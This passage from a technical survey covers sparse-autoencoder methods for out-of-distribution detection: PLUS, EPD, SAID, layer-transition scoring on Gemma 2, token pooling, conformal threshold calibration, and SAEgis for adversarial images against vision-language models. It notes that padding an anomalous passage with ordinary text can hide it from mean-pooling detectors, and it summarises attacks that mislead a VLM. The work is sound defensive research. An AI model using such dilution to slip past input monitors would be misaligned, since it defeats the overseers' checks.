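The SAE is not used after step 3. The 16 coordinates are projections of dense activations, so the score contains no feature values, thresholded or not. Each class's *D*² is a quadratic function of *x*, like the Mahalanobis distance. It can still give different results from a single Mahalanobis distance over all the data, because each class has its own directions and covariance.

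### Gains on near-OOD data, small losses on far-OOD data

Shin and Kim added PLUS to 18 existing detectors, not including EPD, on seven image classifiers. The average AUROC over the two near-OOD datasets rose in all 126 combinations of detector and classifier. Detectors that had been worse than guessing gained the most. On ViT-B/16, GradNorm, which scores inputs by the size of a gradient, rose from 39.3% to 59.4%. MDS++ rose only from 79.9% to 81.1%.

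A higher AUROC did not always mean better detection at a fixed threshold. Average near-OOD FPR95 improved in 122 of the 126 combinations and worsened in the other four, all on ResNet-18 or Wide-ResNet50-2. These four involved the classifier's own confidence and fDBD, a score based on distance to the classifier's decision boundaries.

On far-OOD data, AUROC rose in 321 of 378 comparisons and never fell by more than about 1.8 points. Most of the losses were on Textures, whose close-ups contain no objects and deviate little within a class's subspace. Detectors that were already strong on far-OOD data had the least room to improve. For MDS++ on ViT-B/16, far-OOD AUROC fell from 93.3% to 92.3%, and FPR95 rose from 24.9% to 26.6%. Averaged over all five datasets, PLUS raised this detector's FPR95 from 41.2% to 41.5%.

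Combining two detectors often helps, so Shin and Kim also tried adding an existing detector instead of PLUS. On ViT-B/16, adding PLUS raised near-OOD AUROC by 6.5 points on average, while adding one of six strong detectors raised it by 3.9. Adding PLUS also improved all 714 two-detector combinations across the seven models.

### Which part of PLUS does the work

To find out whether the 16 directions matter, Shin and Kim replaced them with others and kept everything else the same. All rows after the first add the resulting distance to MDS++ at weight 0.5, and the figures are near-OOD AUROC:

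| Directions for each class | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MDS++ alone) | 79.87% | 74.71% | 78.92% | 77.81% |
| 16 most active SAE features | 81.23% | 78.22% | 80.90% | 79.73% |
| 16 random SAE features | 79.34% | 74.83% | 78.00% | 77.66% |
| 16 random orthonormal directions | 79.57% | 74.47% | 78.49% | 77.70% |
| 16 main directions of variation, no SAE | 81.64% | 76.69% | 81.42% | 79.70% |

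Random features and random directions gave essentially no gain, so the gain depends on the choice of class-specific directions. An SAE can supply these directions, but principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a class's dense activations vary most, did equally well on average and was the best choice on five of the seven models. The SAE was more consistent. It never fell more than 0.93 points behind the best alternative, while principal component analysis fell up to 1.91 points behind.

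The method also needs a separate covariance for each class. With the SAE directions but one covariance shared by all classes, AUROC on ResNet-50 was 74.79%, almost the same as with MDS++ alone. On ViT-B/16, the shared covariance gave an AUROC of 80.61% and achieved about half of the full gain.

### Stable averages, unstable images

Oh and colleagues report that normal images preserve a stable pattern specific to their class, whereas Shin and Kim, studying the same kind of features, report that TopK activates a different set on every image. On ViT-B/16, Shin and Kim found an overlap of about 0.09 between two images from the same class, measured as the number of features active in both images divided by the number active in at least one. With 32 active features per image, that is about five shared features.

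Both descriptions can be true, because one concerns averages and the other concerns single images. For example, a class might have 192 features, each active on one in six of its images, independently of the others. An image would then have 32 active features on average, and two images would share an average of 192/36 ≈ 5.3 of them, an overlap of 0.09. Across 1,280 training images, roughly the number ImageNet provides per class, the share that activate a given feature would be about 16.7%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. Averages from two separate batches of this size would therefore be almost identical, even though any two images typically share few active features.

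The averages are also specific to their class. On ViT-B/16, the top 16 features of two unrelated classes have an overlap of 0.003, compared with 0.26 for a class and its nearest neighbour. An overlap of 0.09 is also far above chance, since two random sets of 32 out of 6,144 features would share 0.17 features on average. The two SAEs differ in size and in *k*, so the 0.09 figure may not hold for EPD's SAE. But the features active in EPD's SAE must also vary from image to image, because a typical class uses about 1,440 features (18.8% of the dictionary) and no image activates more than 128.

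EPD therefore cannot detect an OOD image that combines the class's own features in a way no real member would. Suppose the 192 features in the example have equal class means, and an image activates 32 of them equally. Its score is ln 6 = 1.79. An OOD image that activates any other 32 of the 192 equally also scores 1.79, even at half the strength. If half of its active features lie outside the 192, its score rises to ln 12 = 2.48, and EPD can detect it. PLUS avoids this limitation of EPD by measuring every image of a class along the same 16 directions, whether or not TopK keeps those features. Its covariance also records which combinations of values are usual.

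### When the predicted class is wrong

Any class predicted for an OOD image is wrong, and both methods rely on the mismatch between the image's feature pattern and the profile of that class. As with MaSF, a wrong prediction on a normal image can cause a false alarm. ViT-B/16 classifies 81.14% of normal images correctly, so the detector compares the other 19% or so with the profile of the wrong class.

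The effect of a misclassification depends on how similar the two classes are. The mean profiles of Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies have a cosine similarity of 0.939, so mistaking one for the other changes little. The profiles of a Shih-Tzu and a passenger car have a similarity of 0.032, so an image misclassified this way will probably look anomalous. Most mistakes are likely to be between similar classes, but neither paper reports how misclassified normal images score.

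An operator should therefore include misclassified images when setting the threshold. If the operator leaves them out and sets the threshold to flag 5% of correctly classified images, Haroush and colleagues' bound allows an FPR of up to 0.05 × 0.81 + 0.19, or about 23%. PLUS leaves misclassified images out only when it standardises the two scores. This affects the scores' relative weight but not the FPR, provided the operator sets the final threshold on all normal images.

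The stricter version of MaSF checks an image against the profile of every class. This helps keep misclassified normal images from being flagged as OOD, but an OOD image could then match any of 1,000 profiles.

### Near-OOD recall at a 5% FPR

Under Oh and colleagues' definition of FPR95, EPD's recall on near-OOD data at a 5% FPR is 34.8% on ViT-B/16, 31.5% on Swin-T and 37.6% on DINOv2. Shin and Kim based their tests on the code of OpenOOD v1.5, whose paper defines FPR95 the other way round. Their results for older detectors nearly match those in the EPD paper, so both papers probably compute the same quantity. If that quantity is one minus recall, the best of the 18 detectors on each model had the following near-OOD recall:

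| Model | Best detector alone | Best detector with PLUS |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Swin-T | 36.4% | 39.2% |
| MaxViT-T | 35.9% | 37.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 41.0% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.7% | 38.7% |
| Wide-ResNet50-2 | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.1% | 29.6% |

These figures are slightly optimistic because the best detector was chosen using the test results. Even so, PLUS usually adds only two or three percentage points to the best detector's recall, and more than half of the near-OOD images still go undetected. Adding PLUS to GEN, which scores the classifier's output probabilities, gave the highest recall, 47.4%, with 57% on NINCO and 37% on SSB-Hard.

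A newer benchmark is about as hard. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that show something outside the 1,000 classes. They define FPR95 as the share of OOD images accepted, so subtracting it from 100% gives recall at a 5% FPR. No detector they tested exceeded 49% recall at that rate, and the best one on an ordinary classifier reached 35.6%. They did not test EPD or PLUS.

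The 655 images in their dataset also make up 1.3% of the ImageNet validation set, which Zhang and colleagues use as the normal data in their benchmark. A perfect detector would flag all of them, so its measured FPR would be 1.3% on the uncorrected labels.

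## Combining scores across tokens and layers

A detector must combine many feature vectors from each prompt or image into one score. A language model computes dense activations for every token at every layer, and a vision transformer does the same for every patch, a small square of the image. If each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B has an SAE with 16,384 features, a 100-token prompt produces about 43 million pre-activations.

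Some detectors avoid part of the problem. For example, Oh and colleagues score only the token that summarises the whole image. Otherwise a detector can pool over tokens in four common ways:

- The mean averages the scores of all tokens.
- The maximum takes the highest-scoring token.
- Top-share pooling averages a fixed share of the tokens, such as the highest-scoring 1%.
- Last-token pooling scores only the final token, whose activations in a language model can draw on all earlier tokens.

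As when pooling over features, the mean suits an input that is slightly odd throughout, and the maximum suits one with a single odd passage. Suppose token scores on normal data are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and each rule has a 1% FPR at each length. Recall is then:

| Anomaly | Mean, 100 tokens | Maximum, 100 tokens | Mean, 1,000 tokens | Maximum, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
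| One token shifts by 5 | 3% | 90% | 1.5% | 77% |
| Ten tokens shift by 3 | 75% | 93% | 8% | 67% |
| Every token shifts by 0.3 | 75% | 3% | near 100% | 4% |

When only ten tokens are anomalous, lengthening the text from 100 to 1,000 tokens cuts the recall of a detector that averages token scores from 75% to 8%. Someone could therefore hide an anomalous passage from such a detector by surrounding it with ordinary text.

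Top-share pooling averages a fixed percentage of the highest token scores. It falls between max and mean pooling, but how close it is to each depends on the input's length. At 1%, it returns the maximum score for a 100-token input and the average of the ten highest scores for a 1,000-token input.

Using the last token alone works only if the model carries the evidence forward to that token. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tried this approach on Gemma 2 and found it less stable than averaging over tokens.

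### Average the scores, not the pre-activations

A detector can score each token and then pool the scores, or pool each feature's values over the tokens and then score the result. For pre-activations, the second order has a drawback when the pooling rule is the mean. The encoder is linear, so the average of the pre-activations is the pre-activation of the average dense vector:

mean of *z* = *W* × (mean of *x*) + *c*

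Averaging first therefore reduces the whole text to one averaged dense vector before the detector looks for anything unusual.

Suppose a feature's pre-activation has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2 on normal tokens, and one token in a 100-token text reaches 5. The text's average pre-activation rises only from −5.0 to −4.9, which is half the standard deviation of that average. After ReLU, the average rises from about 0.004 to about 0.054, or roughly seven of its standard deviations, because ReLU removes the variation among inactive tokens. The maximum pre-activation also rises clearly, to 5 from its usual value near 0 for a text of this length.

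A detector that averages over tokens may do better with thresholded activations than with pre-activations. If it uses pre-activations, it should take the maximum over tokens or calibrate each token's values before averaging.

### Why long normal inputs exceed a fixed threshold

The maximum has a drawback of its own, because every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If each normal token exceeds the threshold with probability *q*, independently of the others, a normal input of *n* tokens exceeds it with probability

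1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* = 0.01%, this is about 1% at 100 tokens and almost 10% at 1,000. The mean has the opposite problem. An average over few tokens is noisier, so short normal inputs stray further from the usual value. The table shows the FPR at other lengths when the operator has set each threshold for a 1% FPR at 100 tokens:

| Tokens in the input | FPR of the maximum | FPR of the mean |
|---|---|---|
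| 25 | 0.25% | 12% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | near 0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | near 0% |

As with correlated features, dependence between tokens cannot raise the FPR of the maximum above *nq*.

Calibrating on inputs of mixed length fixes only the overall false-positive rate (FPR). If half the normal inputs have 100 tokens and half have 1,000, a threshold on the maximum token score, set for a 1% overall FPR, flags about 0.2% of the short inputs and 1.8% of the long ones. If users later send longer inputs, the overall FPR rises even though individual tokens are no more unusual than before.

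An operator can correct this by comparing each input only with calibration inputs of similar length. In the Gaussian example, the threshold for the maximum would rise from 3.72 at 100 tokens to 4.26 at 1,000. This equalises the FPR but lowers recall on long inputs, as the fall from 90% to 77% in the first table shows. It also needs more data, because splitting 10,000 calibration inputs into ten length groups leaves 1,000 in each, which raises the lowest possible p-value from about 0.0001 to about 0.001.

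### Maximum and top-share pooling on images

Image detectors usually resize their inputs, so every image has the same number of patches and length has no effect. *Hyper-FSAD* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) compares pooling rules for finding defects in photographs of manufactured products. Its detector, which has no SAE, rebuilds each patch's dense activations from similar patches in a few normal images and scores the patch by how much it differs from the rebuilt version. It then pools the patch scores and averages the result with a score for the whole image.

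On MVTecAD, an industrial inspection benchmark, the AUROC for deciding whether an image contains a defect was:

| Pooling over patches | 1 normal image | 2 normal images | 4 normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 96.3% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| Top 1% | 96.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Top 10 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 95.9% |

The maximum and the top 1% are effectively tied, since results for the maximum varied by up to 0.2 points between runs. Xie and colleagues chose the maximum because it has no setting to tune. They say the top ten did worse because defects vary in size, so any fixed number of patches is wrong for some defects. But each image has 784 patches (28 × 28), so the top 1% is also a fixed number, about eight. Averaging eight patches or ten should give nearly the same score, so their explanation does not account for a gap of about one point.

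### Peaks as a sign of normal data

A feature's raw value measures how strongly the network has detected something, whereas the patch scores above measure how unusual each patch is. Normal images often produce the highest raw values, so a high maximum raw value does not always indicate an anomaly.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior*, studied this in the channels of image classifiers, after ReLU. At the same average activation, normal images had clearly higher maxima than OOD images. A channel that has learned a pattern responds strongly where the pattern appears, while an unfamiliar image may cause weak activity all over. Their score, high for normal images, is

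(1/*C*) Σ (maxⱼ / (meanⱼ + 1))²

where *C* is the number of channels, and maxⱼ and meanⱼ are taken over the positions in channel *j*. Take two channels with 16 positions and a mean of 1. If the first has one position at 10 and the rest at 0.4, it contributes (10/2)² = 25. If the second has no value above 1.6, it contributes (1.6/2)² = 0.64. A detector that reads only the means cannot separate them.

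The team multiplied this score by existing ones, after tuning the weights on artificially corrupted normal images. With ImageNet as normal data and MobileNetV2, a small classifier, combining the score with a detector based on the classifier's outputs cut the average FPR95 from 62.4% to 34.1%. If FPR95 has its usual meaning, the share of out-of-distribution inputs detected at a 5% false-positive rate rose from about 38% to 66%. Combining the score with ASH, a stronger detector, cut FPR95 less, from 35.7% to 29.9%. The method worked best near the end of the network.

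For ViT-B/16, the team instead used the largest share of attention that the summary token gives to any one token. With the same output-based detector, average FPR95 fell from 67.4% to 59.9%, so most OOD images still went undetected.

Later detectors keep more statistics of each channel. *DAVIS* (2026) replaces the channel mean with the maximum or adds a multiple of the standard deviation to it, and *Catalyst* (2026) computes a scaling factor from all three statistics. *COMBOOD* (2026), which does not use an SAE, is closer to a pre-activation detector. It records the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer, makes their distributions more symmetric, and standardises them on training data.

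An SAE detector could take each feature's maximum over the tokens and test both tails, as MaSF does with classifier channels. A low maximum would then show that an expected feature never appeared.

### SAID: one SAE per layer

Karmacharya and colleagues use several layers in their detector, which they call SAID (Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection). It works as follows:

1. It trains a separate TopK SAE on each of four layers of an image classifier, using the classifier's training images.
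2. For every class and layer, it stores the mean feature vector of the training images. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that makes 4,000 vectors.
3. For a new image, it finds the predicted class and computes the cosine similarity between the image's features *f*ₗ and the class mean μₗ at each layer *l*:

*s*ₗ = *f*ₗ · μₗ / (‖*f*ₗ‖ ‖μₗ‖)

4. It averages the four similarities and flags the image if the result is below a threshold.

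Suppose a normal image has similarities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 at four layers, which average 0.75. A corrupted photograph might have 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, which average 0.58. A threshold of 0.65 on the average flags the corrupted photograph, even though both images have the same similarities at the last two layers.

On ViT-B/16, the SAEs have 2,048 features, of which 128 are active at the two earlier layers and 384 at the two later ones. On ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, they have 1,024 features with 64 or 96 active. These dictionaries are small, and a large share of their features are active. The paper does not specify how SAID reduces the vision transformer's patch tokens to one vector per layer.

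The team compared SAID with seven older detectors on eight datasets with semantic shift. The table shows recall at a 5% FPR, converted from FPR95. "Best other" is the best of the seven older detectors on each dataset, and in the last row it is the one with the best average.

| OOD dataset | SAID, ViT | Best other, ViT | SAID, ResNet-50 | Best other, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 16.2% | 16.0% | 15.6% | 23.8% |
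| NINCO | 52.2% | 53.1% | 36.7% | 47.3% |
| iNaturalist | 84.8% | 88.4% | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| Textures | 79.8% | 73.7% | 88.5% | 87.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 73.1% | 70.2% | 54.8% | 66.2% |
| MNIST | 96.5% | 89.0% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 93.8% | 88.1% | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| COVID (X-rays) | 92.3% | 89.6% | 91.3% | 95.6% |
| **Average** | 73.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% | 70.7% |

These averages correspond to an FPR95 of 26.4% on the vision transformer and 30.5% on ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, SAID has the highest average AUROC, 89.6% against 89.3% for ViM, but ViM detects slightly more OOD images at a 5% FPR. On SSB-Hard, SAID does no better with ResNet-50 than with the vision transformer. With ResNet-50, it also does worse there than a detector that uses only the classifier's largest raw output.

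The last three datasets raise the average because their greyscale digits, clothing and X-rays are easy to tell from ImageNet photographs. Without them, SAID's average recall on the vision transformer is 61.2%, compared with 59.0% for EPD on the same five datasets, although the two results come from different papers.

Karmacharya and colleagues found cosine similarity the best measure overall, but Oh and colleagues found it much worse than EPD. Differences between their SAEs may explain the disagreement. Oh and colleagues keep at most 1.7% of features, so two images of one class may share few of them, while SAID keeps up to 19%. SAID's detection improved as *k* increased, levelling off at around 448. This suggests that strict thresholding removes useful information, but the team trained a new SAE for each *k*, so the experiment did not test pre-activations directly.

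### Which layers separate which shifts

The best layer depends on the kind of OOD input. On ViT-B/16, SAID separated NINCO's unfamiliar objects and ImageNet-R's drawings, sculptures and other renditions best at the final layer. Textures and the artificially corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C were easier to separate at earlier layers. In a two-dimensional projection of the features, corrupted photographs formed visible clusters at layers 4 and 7 but largely overlapped with normal ones at the final layer. The last layers may discard much of the blur in an image because a classifier learns to give a blurred dog the same label as a sharp one.

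SAID had a higher AUROC on every dataset when it used several layers instead of only the final one. This gain does not require SAEs, since a nearest-neighbour detector improved even more in relative terms with both SAE features and dense activations, though its absolute results remained lower than SAID's. RMDS got worse with several layers in some cases. Xie and colleagues saw a similar gain with dense activations and one normal image. Their AUROC on MVTecAD was 93.5% with layer 6 alone, 92.6% with layer 12 alone and 96.3% with four layers.

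Averaging helps most when the evidence appears at several layers. Suppose four layers have standardised Gaussian scores and the FPR is 5%:

| Anomaly | Affected layer alone | Average, independent layers | Average, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer shifts by 4 | 99% | 64% | 35% |
| All four layers shift by 1.5 | 44% | 91% | 60% |

If an anomaly shows up in only one layer, averaging across layers loses much of the recall that layer would give on its own. Karmacharya and colleagues tried weighting later or earlier layers more, weighting by variance, and taking the highest or lowest similarity. Some weightings did better on one kind of shift, but choosing among them requires knowing which shift to expect, so they kept the plain average. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* also averages over layers. SAID averages raw similarities,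 so a layer whose similarities vary widely on normal images has more influence on the result. Standardising each layer's similarities first would remove that imbalance.

### Transitions between layers in Gemma 2

A plain average treats each layer separately. Shaheen and Mendelson instead model which features tend to follow one another from layer to layer. They want to keep a language model within one domain, for example by rejecting questions about cooking sent to a banking assistant. Their detector needs only in-domain text and works with Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using existing SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer:

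1. At each layer, it encodes every token and averages each feature's thresholded value over the tokens.
2. It removes features that are active too often on general text.
3. It keeps the ten features with the highest averages and records only which ones they are.
4. It compares the ten features at each layer with the ten at the next, using a Markov model, which predicts each layer's features from the preceding layer only.
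5. It averages the resulting scores over all pairs of adjacent layers and flags texts with a high average.

The Markov model estimates how likely feature *j* is at one layer if feature *i* was among the top ten at the layer before:

*p*(*j* | *i*) = (*C*(*i*, *j*) + α) / (*N*(*i*) + α*D*)

Here *C*(*i*, *j*) is the number of in-domain texts in which *i* was followed by *j*, *N*(*i*) is the sum of these counts over all *j*, and *D* is the number of features. The constant α keeps the probability of unseen pairs above zero. The score for two adjacent layers is the average of −ln *p*(*j* | *i*) over the 100 pairs that combine one of ten features from the first layer with one of ten from the second.

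Suppose feature *i* responds to company takeovers and appears in 1,000 in-domain texts. Each text has ten features at the next layer, so *N*(*i*) is 10,000. If *j* responds to financial figures and follows *i* in 800 of these texts, then with α = 1 and *D* = 16,384,

*p*(*j* | *i*) = 801 / 26,384 = 0.030, and −ln *p* = 3.5.

A feature that never followed *i* has probability 1/26,384 and scores 10.2. If 90 of a text's 100 pairs score 3.5 and the other ten score 10.2, the text's average is 4.2. If only 60 pairs score 3.5 and the other 40 score 10.2, the average is 6.2, which marks the text as more anomalous.

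### Do transitions add anything?

Before using the Markov model, Shaheen and Mendelson tested a simpler method. For each layer, they listed every feature that had appeared in the top ten of in-domain texts, then scored a new text by how many of its features were on the list. They did the same with pairs of features from adjacent layers and with triples from three layers. Averaged over 12 pairings of in-domain and OOD data, AUROC was 84.5% for single features, 91.6% for pairs and 91.3% for triples.

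This comparison probably overstates the value of transitions. A feature joins the list after appearing once, so a list of single features soon includes many that are rare in the domain. Pairs are more specific, so their list fills up more slowly. A single-layer score that accounted for how often each feature appears might close part of the gap, but the paper does not report one. The Markov score also rewards features that are common in the domain, whatever preceded them.

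Using more than the preceding layer did not help either. On news topics, two models that can do this reached average AUROCs of 91.2% and 91.0%, compared with 91.9% for the Markov model. Keeping more features slightly lowered the Markov model's AUROC, from 92.8% with ten features to 90.8% with 128.

### Results against a likelihood ratio

The main baseline is a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability that the original model assigns to a text with the probability assigned by a copy fine-tuned on in-domain text. If the fine-tuned copy assigns a much higher probability, the text is probably in-domain. Unlike the transition detector, which needs only counts, this method requires a second version of the model.

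Shaheen and Mendelson treat OOD texts as the positives, so their FPR95 appears to be the FPR at 95% recall, which cannot be converted into recall at a 5% FPR. The results for Gemma 2 2B are:

| Normal data | OOD data | AUROC, transitions | AUROC, likelihood ratio | FPR at 95% recall, transitions | FPR at 95% recall, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 (far) | 97.8% | 99.9% | 11.0% | 0.3% |
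| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI (far) | 97.0% | 99.9% | 19.8% | 0.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE (far) | 98.5% | 99.9% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (far) | 91.7% | 99.8% | 62.4% | 0.7% |
| AGNews, average of four splits | other news topics (near) | 92% | 77% | 36% | 73% |
| SNIPS | other requests (near) | 97.0% | 97.5% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| ROSTD | other requests (near) | 95.3% | 97.3% | 17.6% | 16.9% |
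| CLINC150 | other requests (near) | 73.9% | 86.6% | 83.3% | 56.1% |

On far-OOD text, the likelihood ratio is almost perfect and the transition detector produces many more false alarms. Text length may also affect these results. Newsgroup posts and IMDB film reviews are often long, while the other three OOD datasets contain single sentences or short passages. IMDB is by far the hardest for the transition detector, so the detector may be partly detecting short texts. Matching the datasets by length would show whether it is.

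The transition detector is clearly better on news topics and about equal on SNIPS and ROSTD, two collections of requests to digital assistants. Some of its misses on news are reasonable. When business news was the normal data, the science and technology articles it scored as most normal were mostly about company earnings, such as a report that Intel's profit had risen.

The transition detector fails on CLINC150, where the normal data cover 150 narrow intents, from banking queries to mechanical instructions. Shaheen and Mendelson argue that the SAE's features are too coarse to separate these intents. Many intents activate overlapping sets of features, so normal and OOD requests produce similar transitions. The 9B model does better, with an AUROC of 83.6%, and they suggest that its greater capacity helps. But it did worse than the 2B model on the other three near-OOD benchmarks, so capacity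 cannot be the whole explanation. The single transition table may also contribute, because it merges all 150 intents, so any transition common in one intent counts as normal. A separate table for each intent would work like a class profile, but the detector would then need labelled requests and a way to predict the intent.

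## Setting the threshold for a target false-positive rate

Once the detector gives each input a single score, the operator chooses a target FPR, written α, and sets the threshold as follows:

1. Run the finished detector on *n* normal inputs that played no part in building it.
2. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at rank *r* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
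4. Flag every later input that scores above it.

With 100 calibration inputs and α = 2%, (*n* + 1)(1 − α) is 98.98, which rounds up to 99, so the threshold is the 99th-lowest score, or the second highest. With 40 inputs, the threshold would be the 41st-lowest score, which does not exist, so the detector cannot flag any input. A target of α needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration inputs, which is 49 for 2% and 9,999 for 0.01%.

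The rule is equivalent to computing an empirical p-value for the final score and flagging inputs whose p-value is at most α. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) studied these p-values in detail in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. These conformal p-values are named after conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any score into a decision with a guaranteed average error rate.

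### Why the average FPR is at most α

The guarantee depends on the calibration inputs and the new normal input being exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition.

Suppose no two scores are equal. The new input's score is then equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 possible ranks among all the scores. It lies above the threshold only if it has one of the top *n* + 1 − *r* ranks, so

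average FPR = (*n* + 1 − *r*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The inequality holds because *r* is at least (*n* + 1)(1 − α). Ties can only lower the FPR, since the detector does not flag a score equal to the threshold.

The proof doesn't depend on how the detector computes its scores, so it holds for both pre-activations and thresholded features, with any pooling rule and any shape of distribution. It doesn't guarantee any level of recall, so it also holds for a detector that fails to identify out-of-distribution inputs.

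The "+ 1" matters most when *n* is small. With 100 calibration scores and a 2% target, the threshold should be the 99th-lowest score, which flags 2/101 of new normal inputs on average, or 1.98%. The 98th-lowest score would flag 3/101, or 2.97%, even though only two of the 100 calibration inputs lie above it.

### The FPR of a single threshold

The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. But an operator draws one set, computes one threshold and uses it for every later input. Bates and colleagues warn that an "unlucky" calibration set can make errors systematically too frequent.

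When scores are continuous, we can work out how far the FPR of one threshold strays. Replace each calibration score with the share of all normal inputs that score higher. These shares behave like *n* independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and the share belonging to the threshold is its FPR. Since the threshold is the (*n* + 1 − *r*)th highest score, its FPR is the (*n* + 1 − *r*)th smallest of the uniform draws, which follows the distribution

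Beta(*n* + 1 − *r*, *r*).

For a 2% target, this gives:

| Calibration inputs | Rank of the threshold | Average FPR | Range containing 95% of thresholds | Chance that the FPR exceeds 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1.98% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 981 | 2.00% | 1.2% to 3.0% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 9,801 | 2.00% | 1.7% to 2.3% | near 0% |

As Bates and colleagues note, the spread relative to the target is roughly proportional to 1/√(*n*α), so it depends mainly on *n*α, the expected number of calibration inputs above the threshold. To keep the FPR within about 20% of its target for 95% of calibration sets, *n*α must be about 100. That takes 5,000 inputs for a 2% target, 100,000 for 0.1% and a million for 0.01%.

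*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends 1,000 calibration inputs for most purposes. That is reasonable for a 10% target, since 95% of thresholds then have an FPR between 8.2% and 11.9%. But detectors for rare inputs need targets more like 0.1%. At that target, the threshold is the highest of the 1,000 scores, and its FPR could easily be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.37%.

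### Paying for more certainty

An operator who wants confidence in one particular threshold can raise the rank *r* until the chance that the FPR exceeds α is small enough. This chance equals the chance that at most *n* − *r* of *n* independent events occur, when each has probability α. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does the same calculation in the other direction, using the inverse of the Beta distribution to find the calibration size for a given confidence level.

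Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 2%. With 100 calibration inputs, no rank is high enough, because even a threshold at the highest score has a 0.98¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 13%, of an FPR above 2%. The operator needs at least 149 inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the rank rises from 981 to 988 and the average FPR falls to 1.3%. With 10,000, the rank rises from 9,801 to 9,824 and the average FPR is 1.8%.

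Using a stricter threshold to be more confident of meeting the target FPR lowers recall. Suppose scores on normal inputs are Gaussian and OOD scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 2 standard deviations. A threshold with a 2% FPR then has 48% recall. Tightening it to a 1.3% FPR lowers recall to 41%, while tightening it to 1.8% lowers recall only to 46%. A larger calibration set needs less tightening for the same confidence, so less recall is lost.

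This correction is valid for one target chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also built a correction that covers every threshold at once, for operators who want to look at the whole curve before choosing. It is more conservative, especially at low FPRs. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, one version raises the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, so the operator can no longer set a target below about 0.5%.

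Some operators care less about the FPR than about the share of alarms that are false. If inputs arrive in batches, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit that share. It sorts the *m* p-values in the batch, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest is at most *k*α/*m*, and flags those *k* inputs. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the average share of false alarms at or below α, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. When OOD inputs are rare, the procedure still needs a large calibration set. For it to flag ten inputs in a batch of 10,000 with α = 10%, ten p-values must be 0.0001 or less. With 9,999 calibration inputs, each of those ten inputs must score higher than every calibration input.

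### SAEgis: a 2% target from 100 images

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* presents SAEgis, an SAE detector whose threshold comes from nearly the same rule. It looks for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to make a vision-language model describe something that is not there. The model in the tests is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the detector works as follows:

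1. A TopK SAE turns each image token into 32,768 features, of which 64 are active.
2. For 800 clean and 100 attacked images, the detector scores every feature. The score is the feature's highest activation on any token, multiplied by log(1 + the number of tokens on which it is active).
3. It subtracts each feature's average score on clean images from its average on attacked ones and keeps the 256 features with the largest difference.
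4. For a new image, it counts how many of the 256 are active on each token and averages the counts over the tokens.
5. It flags the image if this average exceeds the 98% quantile of the averages for 100 other clean images.

The count uses features after thresholding. TopK fixes how many features are active on each token but not how many of them belong to the selected 256, so the count can vary between images. If an image has four tokens with 0, 2, 1 and 5 active features from the selected set, its score is 2.

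Step 3 needs attacked images, but in one test ten were enough for an F1 score of about 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and precision is the share of flagged images that are attacked. The paper also tests the SAE's reconstruction error as an anomaly score, but this error was nearly the same for clean and attacked images.

The tests used two collections of natural images (NIPS17 and LLaVA), one of medical images, an older attack (SSA-CWA) and two stronger ones (M-Attack and FOA-Attack). Every test set contained 100 clean and 100 attacked images. The dense baseline averages the dense activations of clean and attacked images and checks which average a new image resembles more. PIP, an earlier method, trains a classifier on the model's attention. Each cell gives average precision, then recall:

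| Detector | Same dataset and attack | New dataset | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, one layer | 98.1%, 89.9% | 93.3%, 85.3% | 95.2%, 40.7% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.7%, 97.0% | 93.1%, 96.2% | 98.6%, 95.8% |
| Dense baseline, one layer | 98.3%, 88.4% | 67.8%, 92.5% | 96.3%, 43.0% |
| Dense baseline, three layers | 97.6%, 98.6% | 71.4%, 99.9% | 99.3%, 96.8% |
| PIP | 97.8%, 92.4% | 96.8%, 70.4% | 97.6%, 83.2% |

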